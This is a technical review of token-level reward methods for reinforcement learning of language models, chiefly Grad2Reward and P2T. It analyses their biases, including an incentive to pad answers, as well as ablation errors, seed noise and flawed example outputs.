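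Length also affects Grad2Reward's own order. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), which introduces another method for dividing rubric rewards among tokens, describes the general problem. When a method normalises over the tokens of all answers together, long answers dominate the mean and standard deviation because they contribute more tokens. If the example had a failed answer of 40 words, the mean return would fall from 0.28 to 0.05, and the advantage of "slowly" would rise from −0.35 to +0.49, even though the successful answer had not changed.

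*Rubrics to Tokens* compares joint normalisation with normalising inside each answer. With Qwen3-4B, normalising inside each answer raised the share of prompts that met every constraint on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 30.95% to 34.69%. It also did better in most of the other comparisons, though often by a smaller margin. Grad2Reward couldn't simply switch, because normalising inside each answer removes the difference between good and bad answers. *Rubrics to Tokens* restores that difference by adding an ordinary GRPO advantage.

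### When it is safe to leave out earlier rewards

Leaving earlier rewards out of a return normally reduces the noise in the estimate and, as Stanford's *2. Policy Gradients* explains, keeps it *unbiased*, meaning the average update stays the same.

The argument starts from the update that multiplies every token by the total reward. OpenAI's *Extra Material* splits that total into single rewards and looks at each pair of an action and a reward. For token $t$ and the reward $r_u$ of an earlier token $u$, the term is

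$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r_u \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big]$$

Suppose that $r_u$ depends only on the tokens before $t$. Once we fix those tokens, $r_u$ is a constant, and we can take it outside the average over the possible choices of $y_t$. That average is

$$\sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

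The term averages to zero, so leaving it out doesn't change the average result. OpenAI writes each reward as a function of a state, the action taken in it and the next state, which satisfies the condition.

Grad2Reward's token rewards don't meet this condition. The judge reads the finished answer, so the last word can change the gradient at the first word. The last word also adds a term to the softmax's denominator, which changes every share, and it can reverse the verdict, which changes all the token rewards. The omitted term is then generally not zero, and the update is biased without it.

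With a single criterion, the return at token $t$ is

$$G_t = r \Big(1 - \sum_{u<t} \alpha_u\Big)$$

This is the reward of the whole answer times the share of the credit that falls on token $t$ and the tokens after it. A policy can raise it by earning a higher reward or by moving credit towards the end of the answer.

Padding is one way to do that. Suppose the policy has written "Give 150 mEq" and continues either with "slowly" or with a five-word phrase that means the same. Each of the five words scores 0.1, the same as "slowly", and the earlier scores don't change. The judge accepts both answers, so both earn a reward of 1, but the five words receive 46% of it and "slowly" receives 15%. The return at the fourth word is therefore 0.46 for the long version and 0.15 for the short one, so the update favours the long one. If each token received the total reward, neither version would have an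 advantage.

The bias can even favour an ending that earns less. Ignoring the other criteria, suppose one ending meets an important criterion worth 0.7 points and another meets an optional criterion worth 0.3. If the judge accepted the important criterion largely because of earlier sentences, perhaps only 20% of its points go to the first ending, and the return where that ending begins is 0.14. If 80% of the optional criterion's points go to the second ending, the return there is 0.24, and the policy learns to prefer the second ending.

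The first token doesn't have this problem because no rewards come before it, but the return leaves out more and more of the reward at later tokens.

For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues use a version that limits the damage. A reward model gives the finished solution a score $V$, and Grad2Reward takes the gradient of that score. Each token's reward is its share $\alpha_t$, without multiplying by $V$, and the last token gets $V$ on top. Since every return includes the last token, every token gets the full score:

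$$G_t = V + \sum_{u \ge t} \alpha_u$$

The shares add up to 1 whether the solution is correct or wrong, so their total doesn't distinguish the two. $V$ does that, and it is the same at every token, as in GRPO. The shares add a bonus that starts at 1 and shrinks towards the end, dropping most at the tokens that influenced the reward model most. A policy can still gain by moving credit towards the end, but every return includes the full final score.

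### Criteria that the answer fails

With a rubric, Grad2Reward uses gradients only for the criteria that an answer meets, so a failed criterion adds nothing to any token's reward. If other answers in the group meet that criterion, they raise the group mean, which lowers the advantage of every token in the failing answer by the same amount.

Some failures can be traced to a specific part of the answer. Answer A fails the criterion about the 150 mEq dose because it recommends 780, and the gradient of the probability of "false" might well point to that number, but Grad2Reward doesn't use that gradient. More is lost because the judge's instructions count a criterion with several parts as failed if any part is missing. One criterion asks for the steps to 780 mEq followed by the safer dose. Answer A gives only the steps, so they earn nothing under that criterion.

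Other methods assign credit for failed criteria as well. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, compare each answer with its group on every criterion separately. The credit of answer $i$ for criterion $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{w_j (c_{ij} - \bar c_j)}{\sum_l w_l}$$

where $\bar c_j$ is the fraction of the group that meets the criterion. Of the four bicarbonate answers, only B recommends the safe dose. It gets $0.75/5.3 = +0.14$ for that criterion, and each of the others gets $-0.25/5.3 = -0.05$. CoCA then divides each amount among the tokens, without judge gradients, according to how much the policy's next-token probabilities change when the policy also sees the criterion. Such differences are common within an answer. In 54.6% of the medical answers and 50.4% of the science answers, Zhu and colleagues found at least one criterion whose credit had the opposite sign to the answer's overall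 advantage.

Omissions are harder to attribute, because missing words have no tokens. *Rubrics to Tokens* trains a model to find the tokens responsible for meeting or breaking a constraint, and gives those tokens a negative reward if the answer breaks it. When a story contained the forbidden word "ride", the model picked out the word and its neighbours. When an answer began with "Answer:" instead of the required "My Answer:", the relevance scores fell sharply across the whole text. CoCA may handle omissions better, since the policy's predictions should change most where the missing material belongs.

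Grad2Reward does locate faults that a rubric lists as criteria with negative weights. The judge is told to return "true" if the answer has the fault, so there is a verdict to differentiate. The tokens that most influenced that verdict get the largest share of the penalty. If the scores in the four-word example were for a fault worth −1, the second word would get a token reward of −0.594.

This makes a rubric's wording matter in a way it doesn't under GRPO. A rubric can include "mentions the risk of overcorrection" with a weight of 1, or "fails to mention the risk of overcorrection" with a weight of −1. The judge's prompt gives a criterion of the second form as an example, "fails to give the user accurate information". If the points are divided by the same total either way, switching between the two wordings shifts every answer's reward by the same amount, which GRPO removes when it subtracts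 the group mean.

With the positive wording, Grad2Reward divides a reward among the tokens of answers that mention the risk, and with the negative wording, it divides a penalty among the tokens of answers that don't. We can illustrate this with two four-word answers, one of each kind, by giving the example's scores to whichever one the judge marks "true".

| Wording | Answer that mentions the risk | Answer that omits it |
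|---|---|---|
| "Mentions the risk", +1 | 1.89, 1.47, −0.09, −0.35 | −0.73 each |
| "Fails to mention the risk", −1 | +0.73 each | −1.89, −1.47, +0.09, +0.35 |

With the negative wording, particular tokens do receive blame for the omission. But the shares have to add up to 1, so the penalty would fall on some words in the answer even if none of them had anything to do with the omission.

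## What the Grad2Reward experiments found

Zhang and colleagues compared Grad2Reward with two methods that give each answer a single reward. It beat plain GRPO in every comparison, by 2.5 points out of 100 on average. The gain looks real, but the experiments can't show how much of it comes from the judge's gradient.

### Three policies, four datasets and two graders

The policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's text lists Qwen2.5-3B as the middle model, but the results are for Llama-3.2-3B.) The two medical datasets were HealthBench, with 4,500 training questions, and RaR-Medicine, from Gunjal and colleagues, with 17,011. The other two were ResearchQA, with 16,961 training questions from 75 academic fields and rubrics based on survey articles, and RaR-Science, with 16,365 training questions.

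Each dataset also has 500 test questions that the policies never trained on. Two larger models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, graded the test answers against the rubrics.

The experiments compared Grad2Reward with GRPO using the ordinary rubric reward, and with RuscaRL. RuscaRL also gives one reward per answer, but it uses the rubric during training to guide the policy towards answers it might not otherwise try. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the leading method for open-ended tasks. The table gives the scores from the Qwen grader.

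| Policy | Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| | GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| | RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | **44.1** |
| | Grad2Reward | **44.5** | **35.5** | **55.0** | 43.5 |
| 3B | None | 44.4 | 45.3 | 59.9 | 40.0 |
| | GRPO | 46.2 | 48.0 | 63.2 | 41.1 |
| | RuscaRL | 47.4 | **50.5** | 63.5 | 41.4 |
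| | Grad2Reward | **49.4** | 49.8 | **63.6** | **43.6** |
| 8B | None | 45.5 | 54.9 | 63.3 | 53.6 |
| | GRPO | 47.8 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 54.5 |
| | RuscaRL | 48.6 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 56.2 |
| | Grad2Reward | **51.1** | **62.1** | **68.9** | **56.7** |

With both graders, there are 24 comparisons, and Grad2Reward came first in 20. RuscaRL won the other four:

- the 1.5B policy on RaR-Science with the Qwen grader (44.1 against 43.5)
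- the 3B policy on RaR-Medicine with the Qwen grader (50.5 against 49.8)
- the 3B policy on RaR-Medicine with the Mistral grader (51.8 against 51.6)
- the 3B policy on ResearchQA with the Mistral grader (59.4 against 59.2)

Grad2Reward beat RuscaRL by an average of 1.3 points over all 24 comparisons. The average lead was 2.5 points on HealthBench and 0.8 points on the other three datasets, so HealthBench accounts for about half of the overall lead.

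On HealthBench, Grad2Reward raised the 8B policy's score by 5.6 points, more than twice as much as GRPO, which raised it by 2.3.

The two graders often score the same answers differently. After Grad2Reward training, the 1.5B policy scored 44.5 on HealthBench with the Qwen grader and 36.4 with the Mistral grader, but on RaR-Science it scored 43.5 with Qwen and 53.1 with Mistral. The graders are much more consistent in how they rank the methods. Both scored Grad2Reward above GRPO for every policy and dataset, so the gain over GRPO doesn't depend on a single grader.

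### Fewer training steps

Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO took 1.7 to 1.9 times as many training steps as Grad2Reward to reach the same level of performance on HealthBench and RaR-Medicine.

Each step of Grad2Reward takes longer, though, because the judge needs a backward pass for every criterion that an answer meets. With 1.8 times fewer steps, Grad2Reward saves time only if each step takes less than 1.8 times as long. That seems likely, since a policy writes its answers one token at a time while a backward pass handles all the tokens together, but Zhang and colleagues report the number of steps, not the training time.

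They also report that Grad2Reward finished ahead of GRPO by 13% on HealthBench and 12% on RaR-Medicine with the Qwen grader, and by 12% and 8% with the Mistral grader. Three of these figures match the main results for the 1.5B policy, but the 12% for RaR-Medicine doesn't, because the scores there rise from 32.7 to 35.5, which is only 9%.

### The wrong baseline in the ablation

An *ablation* changes one part of a method to see how much that part matters. Zhang and colleagues changed only the attribution score, replacing gradient × embedding with the size of the gradient. They tried both the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, and the L2 norm, which is the gradient's ordinary length. Neither norm can be negative, so a token that pushed the judge towards "false" can get as large a reward as one that pushed it towards "true".

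The ablation's "Vanilla-GRPO" row contains the untrained policy's scores, not GRPO's. Both norms easily beat those scores on all four datasets. The table below adds GRPO's scores from the main results.

| 1.5B policy | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vanilla-GRPO" in the ablation | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| GRPO in the main results | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
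| L1 norm | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| L2 norm | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Gradient × embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

Both norms do worse than the trained GRPO policy on HealthBench and RaR-Science, better on the other two datasets, and no better on average. Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that every gradient-based variant notably improves on GRPO. They are also wrong to say that gradient × embedding is consistently the best variant, since the L1 norm did better on ResearchQA.

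The error appears in the February 2026 preprint. In September, the same group published a follow-up on model judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still cites the February preprint and doesn't run Grad2Reward again.

With the right baseline, the ablation is better evidence for gradient × embedding than Zhang and colleagues realised. The two norms also produce token rewards and replace GRPO's single advantage with returns that fall from one token to the next. If those changes were enough to raise the scores, the norms should have beaten GRPO too. The exception is ResearchQA, where all three variants gained about 2 points and gradient × embedding has no clear advantage.

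However, the softmax is sensitive to the size of the scores, and the three kinds of score have very different sizes. This policy's embeddings have 1,536 coordinates, and if all of them are equally large, the L1 norm is 39 times the L2 norm. With the same temperature, the L1 norm could give nearly all of the reward to a few tokens while the L2 norm spreads it more evenly. The norms may therefore have done worse because their temperature was wrong, not because they lack a sign. Tuning the temperature separately for each variant would settle this.

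### Stronger judges add little

Zhang and colleagues expected a frozen copy of the policy to be a good enough judge because language models are often better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. To see how much a better judge would help, they trained the 1.5B policy with three larger judges.

| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
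| Copy of the policy (1.5B) | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

A judge with 20 times as many parameters raised the average by only 0.7 points. That judge even had an advantage, since it appears to be the same model that graded the test answers.

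This result makes the method cheaper to use, but it may have little to do with gradients. In the follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the same 1.5B policy with plain GRPO. When the judge returned only a verdict, as it does in Grad2Reward, replacing a 3B judge with GPT-OSS-20B changed the average score over four tests only from 28.6 to 28.5. These scores are lower because a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers. Small policies may gain little from a better judge, however the verdict is turned into a reward.

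Training GRPO with the same three larger judges would have been a useful comparison. If GRPO improved more than Grad2Reward did, part of the benefit of token rewards would come from making up for a weak judge, and Grad2Reward would matter less to a developer who has a strong one.

### A different algorithm and unfamiliar questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested the RLOO variant. With the 1.5B policy, Grad2Reward again had the highest score on every dataset.

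| 1.5B policy, trained with RLOO | One reward per answer | RuscaRL | Grad2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 39.3 | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 33.5 | 32.5 | 33.9 |
| ResearchQA | 52.2 | 49.3 | 57.2 |
| RaR-Science | 41.0 | 42.3 | 42.8 |

The average gain over one reward per answer was 2.7 points, close to the 2.9 points with GRPO, but the gains on individual datasets were quite different. The gain rose from 1.9 points to 5.0 on ResearchQA and fell from 2.8 to 0.4 on RaR-Medicine. RuscaRL also went from slightly above the single-reward baseline on ResearchQA to 2.9 points below it. The choice of algorithm may explain some of these changes, but they also suggest that a gain measured on one dataset can easily be off by a couple of points.

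Other tests used questions from a dataset that the policy hadn't trained on. After training on RaR-Medicine, the Grad2Reward policy scored 42.1 on HealthBench, against 37.6 for GRPO and 37.3 for RuscaRL. It also beat the GRPO policy trained on HealthBench itself, which scored 39.5. What the policy learned from RaR-Medicine therefore carried over to HealthBench. It may have learned better medical reasoning, or a general habit that rubrics reward, such as covering more points.

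After training on RaR-Science, Grad2Reward scored 48.6 on ResearchQA, GRPO 45.1 and RuscaRL 46.2. Zhang and colleagues also tested these policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Grad2Reward scored 26.1%, GRPO 24.7% and RuscaRL 25.6%. Guessing would give 25%, and the highest and lowest scores differ by less than three questions, but Zhang and colleagues take Grad2Reward's higher score as a sign of better factual accuracy.

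### Mathematics without step labels

For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used the version of Grad2Reward that adds a reward model's score at the last token. They trained the policy Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this version and compared the results with those of three methods that use a PRM trained on step labels. The table gives the percentage of problems each policy solved on its first attempt.

| Benchmark | Grad2Reward | PURE | PQM | Standard PRM |
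|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | **77.6** | 76.0 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| Minerva Math | **36.7** | 30.8 | 34.1 | 36.3 |
| OlympiadBench | **38.3** | 36.7 | 34.3 | 32.5 |
| AIME 2024 | **26.6** | **26.6** | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | **16.6** | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | **70.0** | 52.5 | 57.5 |

Grad2Reward was best on four benchmarks, tied with PURE on one and lost to it on one. Some of these differences are small. Grad2Reward led by one problem out of 30 on AIME 2025, and beat PURE by 8 problems out of 500 on MATH500. Still, matching PURE without any step labels would be useful.

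We can't tell from the results whether the gradient helped. Every token's return includes the reward model's full score, so the policy would learn from that score even if the token shares were meaningless. Zhang and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison, which is the same training run with the score and no shares. They also don't report a run that rewards solutions whose final answer matches the answer key, which is the usual method in mathematics.

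### Equal shares and shuffled shares

The open-ended experiments lack a similar comparison. Grad2Reward differs from GRPO in both how it divides the reward and how it computes advantages. To separate the effects of these two changes, a run could give each token in an answer of $T$ tokens an equal share, $1/T$, of the reward and compute returns and advantages as Grad2Reward does. If this run did as well as Grad2Reward, the gradient would be unnecessary.

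Equal shares also favour padding. If answers of 4 and 8 tokens each earn a reward of 1, the return at the fourth token is 0.25 in the short answer (one of four shares) and 0.625 in the long one (five of eight). Longer answers have room to meet more criteria, so equal shares could raise the test scores by making answers longer.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the answers were. They print one pair of answers to the same question. The baseline's answer is about 210 words long and the Grad2Reward policy's is about 400. One pair is weak evidence, but average lengths would be easy to report, and comparing answers of similar length would show whether the gain remains.

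Equal shares would also train the policy on groups in which every answer earns the same reward, which GRPO can't use. Grad2Reward's returns differ from token to token in such a group, unless every reward is zero. If both answers in the earlier four-word example had been accepted, with the same shares, the four words in each would have had advantages of 1.20, 0.76, −0.85 and −1.12. In the follow-up's GRPO runs with the 1.5B policy and a 3B judge that gave only verdicts, 9.5% of the medical groups and 7.7% of the science groups had identical rewards. It isn't clear whether learning from such groups helps or just adds noise.

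The ablation gives some reason to doubt that these side effects explain everything, since the two norms should have produced them too. But if the norms put nearly all the reward on a few tokens, the side effects would have been different. Giving every token an equal share of the reward would be a cleaner test.

A narrower test would compute the shares from the gradient as usual and then shuffle them among the tokens of the same answer. The returns would still drop sharply at some tokens and hardly at all at others, but in arbitrary places. If the scores stayed the same, it wouldn't matter which tokens received the large shares. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights in DATC, the scores fell below those of plain GRPO, so the positions mattered for that method. Grad2Reward uses its gradients quite differently and would need its own test.

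### Repeated runs and human graders

Two training runs with identical settings can end with different scores because the policy samples its answers randomly. Zhang and colleagues give one score for each setting, with no measure of this variation. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show which differences between settings are larger than chance would produce.

The follow-up gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. With plain GRPO, the 1.5B policy and a 3B judge that gave only verdicts, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points on HealthBench, 1.2 on RaR-Medicine, 1.9 on ResearchQA and 0.4 on RaR-Science. In one setup where the judge gave ratings from 0 to 10, the standard deviation reached 7.1 points on ResearchQA.

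These policies trained on the two RaR datasets, so the fairest comparison is with Grad2Reward's results on unfamiliar questions. If two single runs are equally noisy, the standard deviation of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either run. On ResearchQA this is 2.7 points, so Grad2Reward's 3.5-point lead over GRPO could well be luck. On HealthBench it is 1.0 point, and the lead was 4.5 points.

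The HealthBench noise estimate may be too low, because GPT-OSS-120B is a much stricter grader than the Qwen grader. It gave the GRPO policy 14.9 points, while the Qwen grader had given a similar policy 37.6. If the noise grows in proportion to the scores, it would be about 2.5 points, and the lead would still be nearly twice that.

Grad2Reward also beat GRPO in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset in the main results, which provides some repetition. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 4,096 times. More seeds are therefore unlikely to overturn the finding that Grad2Reward does better than GRPO in this setup. They would be more useful for measuring the size of the gain on a particular dataset and for comparing Grad2Reward with RuscaRL, where many of the differences are around a point or less.

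The judge and both graders are language models working from the same rubrics, so they may share errors that more seeds would not reveal. Human experts could tell whether the answers with higher scores are better. The one pair of answers that Zhang and colleagues print suggests this is worth checking. The user asks which malaria drug to take for a trip to the tropics but doesn't yet know the exact destination. The baseline lists four drugs and gives nearly the same description of each. The Grad2Reward policy covers regional risk, two species of parasite, side effects and mosquito nets, and Zhang and colleagues call its advice systematic and accurate.

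It is more thorough, but it first says that chloroquine doesn't work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, and later that chloroquine is effective against most strains of malaria. It recommends taking the drugs for at least six months against *Plasmodium vivax*, although the right period depends on the drug and the length of the trip. It also leaves out doxycycline, a standard choice that the baseline mentioned. A doctor would probably notice all of these problems, but a model that checks one criterion at a time may miss an error that no criterion covers.

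## How P2T splits a step's score among its tokens

Grad2Reward uses the judge's gradient to distribute the whole reward among tokens, while P2T (short for "process-to-token") uses the gradient only to distribute a bonus. Every token keeps the advantage that GRPO computed from the final answer and also receives the score that a process reward model gave to its step. The bonus is added to that score.

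### A bonus on top of the step's score

The PRM reads a solution from left to right and scores each step from the text up to the end of that step. Wu and colleagues call the change in a step's score $R_s$ when a null token, normally the padding token, replaces one of its tokens that token's *influence*. P2T estimates it from the gradient $g_i$ of $R_s$:

$$I_i \approx g_i^\top(e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

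Here $e_i$ and $e_\varnothing$ are the embeddings of the token and the null token. A positive influence means that the token raised the score.

One backward pass covers one step's score, so a solution with ten steps should need ten passes. A single pass through the sum of the scores would mix a token's influence on its own step with its influence on later ones. Ten passes still take much less compute than a separate run for each of several hundred tokens.

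P2T then ignores the sign of each influence and computes the token's share of the total:

$$w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}, \qquad r_i = R_s + \eta \, w_i R_s$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the step, and the *strength* $\eta$ is 0.5 by default. The first term of the token reward $r_i$ is the baseline that Grad2Reward lacks. Finally, P2T adds the token reward to GRPO's advantage for the whole answer, giving $\hat A + \alpha r_i$ with $\alpha = 1$.

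P2T doesn't add up the rewards of later tokens, so it avoids the advantage that Grad2Reward gives to early tokens. Unlike RUDDER, it doesn't preserve the total reward. The token rewards in a step of $N$ tokens add up to $(N + \eta) R_s$ rather than $R_s$.

### Rewarding the token that lowered the score

Suppose a step of four tokens scores 0.8 and the influences are 0.1, −0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. Their absolute values add up to 0.5, so the second token has 60% of the total influence. Its bonus is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. Wu and colleagues also tried a signed version, which subtracts the bonus when the influence is negative:

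$$r_i = R_s + \eta \, \text{sign}(I_i) \, w_i |R_s|$$

The table shows both versions, for this step and for one with the same influences and a score of −0.8.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step score 0.8, magnitude | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Step score 0.8, signed | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
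| Step score −0.8, magnitude | −0.88 | −1.04 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Step score −0.8, signed | −0.72 | −1.04 | −0.76 | −0.76 |

In the good step, the default version gives the largest reward to the one token that lowered the PRM's score. If the step belonged to a failed answer with a GRPO advantage of −1, that token would end up with +0.04 and the other three with −0.12 or −0.16, so training would encourage only the token that lowered the score.

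In the bad step, both versions penalise the second token most. Wu and colleagues have this case in mind when they say P2T puts the heaviest penalty on the tokens responsible for an error. But this requires negative scores, and their default PRM for text may not produce many.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced that model, gives its scores for two solutions to the problem of finding the largest value of $1/b^2 - a^2$ when $a$ lies between −6 and −2 and $b$ between 3 and 5. One solution includes a step to minimize $-a^2$, which should be maximized. The score drops from 0.895 to 0.297 at that step, so the PRM does detect the mistake, but the score is still positive. Over both solutions, the step scores range from 0.108 to 0.999.

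With a score of 0.297, a token with 60% of the influence would get a reward of 0.39 and one with 10% would get 0.31, so the token that probably caused the low score would again get the larger reward. Rescaling the scores to run from −1 to 1 would turn 0.297 into −0.406 and give that token the largest penalty, as intended. Wu and colleagues don't mention any rescaling.

P2T measures influence only within a step, so it misses how a mistake affects later steps. In the same example, the step after the mistake scored 0.238 and the next one 0.280, although the latter only adds two fractions, and does so correctly. Its low score is split among its own tokens, which didn't cause it, while the words that did cause it receive a share of only their own step's score.

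### Better results on every benchmark

Wu and colleagues trained five policies both with GRPO alone and with GRPO plus P2T, keeping the other settings the same. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across seven mathematics benchmarks for the text models and five benchmarks with images for the last model. Qwen3-1.7B appears twice because it can answer with or without long reasoning first.

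| Policy | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, short reasoning | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (images) | 52.9 | 54.9 | 57.5 |

P2T was ahead in all 40 combinations of model setting and benchmark. Chance can't explain that, so the full method helps in this setup. The gains were largest on competition problems. For the text models, they averaged 4.0 to 12.2 points on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, compared with 0.6 to 5.8 on the easier MATH-500. Wu and colleagues suggest that harder problems need longer reasoning, where one faulty step can ruin the answer and precise credit matters more. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done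 by comparing long and short solutions to problems of similar difficulty.

In another experiment, which included programming problems, P2T averaged 40.7%, against 33.5% for GRPO. Two other methods that reward single tokens, PRIME and SPRO, reached 36.0% and 38.4%. Neither uses a ready-made PRM, whereas P2T uses ReasonFlux-PRM, which was trained partly on GPT-4o's ratings of reasoning steps. P2T therefore had access to outside knowledge that the other methods lacked.

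P2T also needed a third to a quarter as many training steps to match GRPO's best result on AIME 2025 with a 1.5B policy. It is less clear whether it saved time, because Wu and colleagues don't report training times. Comparing methods by training time instead of steps can reverse a result. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that scores partial solutions by sampling continuations from them. It led GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates but trailed by 7.8 points after the same training time. P2T generates no extra text, so its overhead should be far lower, but it does have to run a 7B PRM forwards and backwards.

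### How much comes from the splitting

The comparison with GRPO tests two changes at once, because P2T adds a PRM and also splits each step's score among its tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wu and colleagues also tested an intermediate method, which uses the PRM but gives every token in a step that step's score.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 48.0 |
| Plus step scores | 50.6 |
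| Plus step scores split by P2T | 53.8 |

The step scores account for 2.6 points of the gain and the splitting for 3.2, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the splitting is the main source of the improvement. This experiment is the most important in the paper because it holds the PRM fixed. But they ran it for only one policy, so we don't know how LLaMA's much larger gain of 9.4 points divides between the two. The paper also doesn't explain how it matches LLaMA's tokens to those of the Qwen-based PRM, which tokenizes text differently.

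A gain of 3.2 points is surprising because the formula's bonuses are so small. The bonuses in a step add up to $\eta R_s$, or half the step score, however many tokens the step has. In a 200-token step with a score of 0.8, the baselines add up to 160 and the bonuses to 0.4. Even a token with a tenth of all the influence gets a reward of 0.84, compared with about 0.80 for an ordinary token. It is hard to see how such a small adjustment could improve the policy more than the step scores themselves do.

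The results for different strengths are just as odd.

| Strength $\eta$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50.6 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 53.2 |

Raising the bonus from 0 to 0.25 adds 2.9 points, but raising it further to 1 changes almost nothing. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that the run without a bonus was unlucky, or that the code scales the shares differently from the printed formula. The obvious check is to repeat the runs at 0 and 0.5 with several random seeds, but the paper gives only one result per setting.

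Some of the noise comes from the tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeated evaluations of the same model, with the largest swings on small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Wu and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging eight answers per problem. If each of the three small benchmarks has a standard deviation in that range before this averaging, the difference between two seven-benchmark averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 1.9 points. Differences between training runs add more noise. The 3.2-point difference is probably not all noise, but it could easily be off by half.

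Another reason for caution is that all of P2T's text ablations use Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that can improve even when its rewards are meaningless. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training it with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds a similar effect for this model but little or no benefit for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues don't report a control that shuffles the shares within each step, which would show whether it matters which tokens get the bonus.

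### Does the sign help or hurt?

The version that uses the sign of each token's estimated influence scored 52.6, and the version that ignores it scored 53.8. This would be surprising if the estimates were accurate, because the sign indicates whether a token helped.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms usually don't balance within a step. In the four-token example, the signed bonuses add up to −0.08 even though the step was good, while the unsigned ones add up to +0.4. Rescaling the positive and negative terms so that they cancel would test this explanation, but the paper leaves better use of the sign to future work.

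Alternatively, the gradient may identify important tokens but often get the direction wrong, in which case ignoring the sign would remove an error. Wu and colleagues could check this by replacing the tokens in a few hundred steps and comparing the true influences with the estimates, but they report no such comparison. The 1.2-point gap is also small enough to be chance.

A more basic problem with this result is that Wu and colleagues report the same two numbers, 52.6 and 53.8, for a different comparison in the conference version of June 2026. In that version, 52.6 is the result for a single gradient and 53.8 is the result for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path. If the June labels are right, the headline result needed several gradients per step, and the ablation provides no evidence about the sign.

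The June version also computes the shares differently, applying a softmax to the signed influences much as Grad2Reward does. At a strength of 0.5, the four tokens in the example would get 0.91, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.91, so the token that lowered the score would get the smallest reward instead of the largest. The June version also sets $\alpha$ to 0.1 for models with short reasoning, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas the October revision uses 1 for all models. Yet the benchmark scores that appear in both versions are identical, so at most one of the two descriptions can match the runs behind them. The ablation is therefore weak evidence for ignoring the sign.

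In Grad2Reward's ablation, by contrast, replacing gradient × embedding with the size of the gradient lowered the average score. The two results don't strictly conflict, because P2T drops only the sign, while Grad2Reward's replacement also drops the token's embedding.

### The choice of null token

The reference input made a larger difference than the sign.

| Null token | Average score |
|---|---|
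| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Mean of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| Zero vector | 51.4 |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3 |
| No splitting, for comparison | 50.6 |

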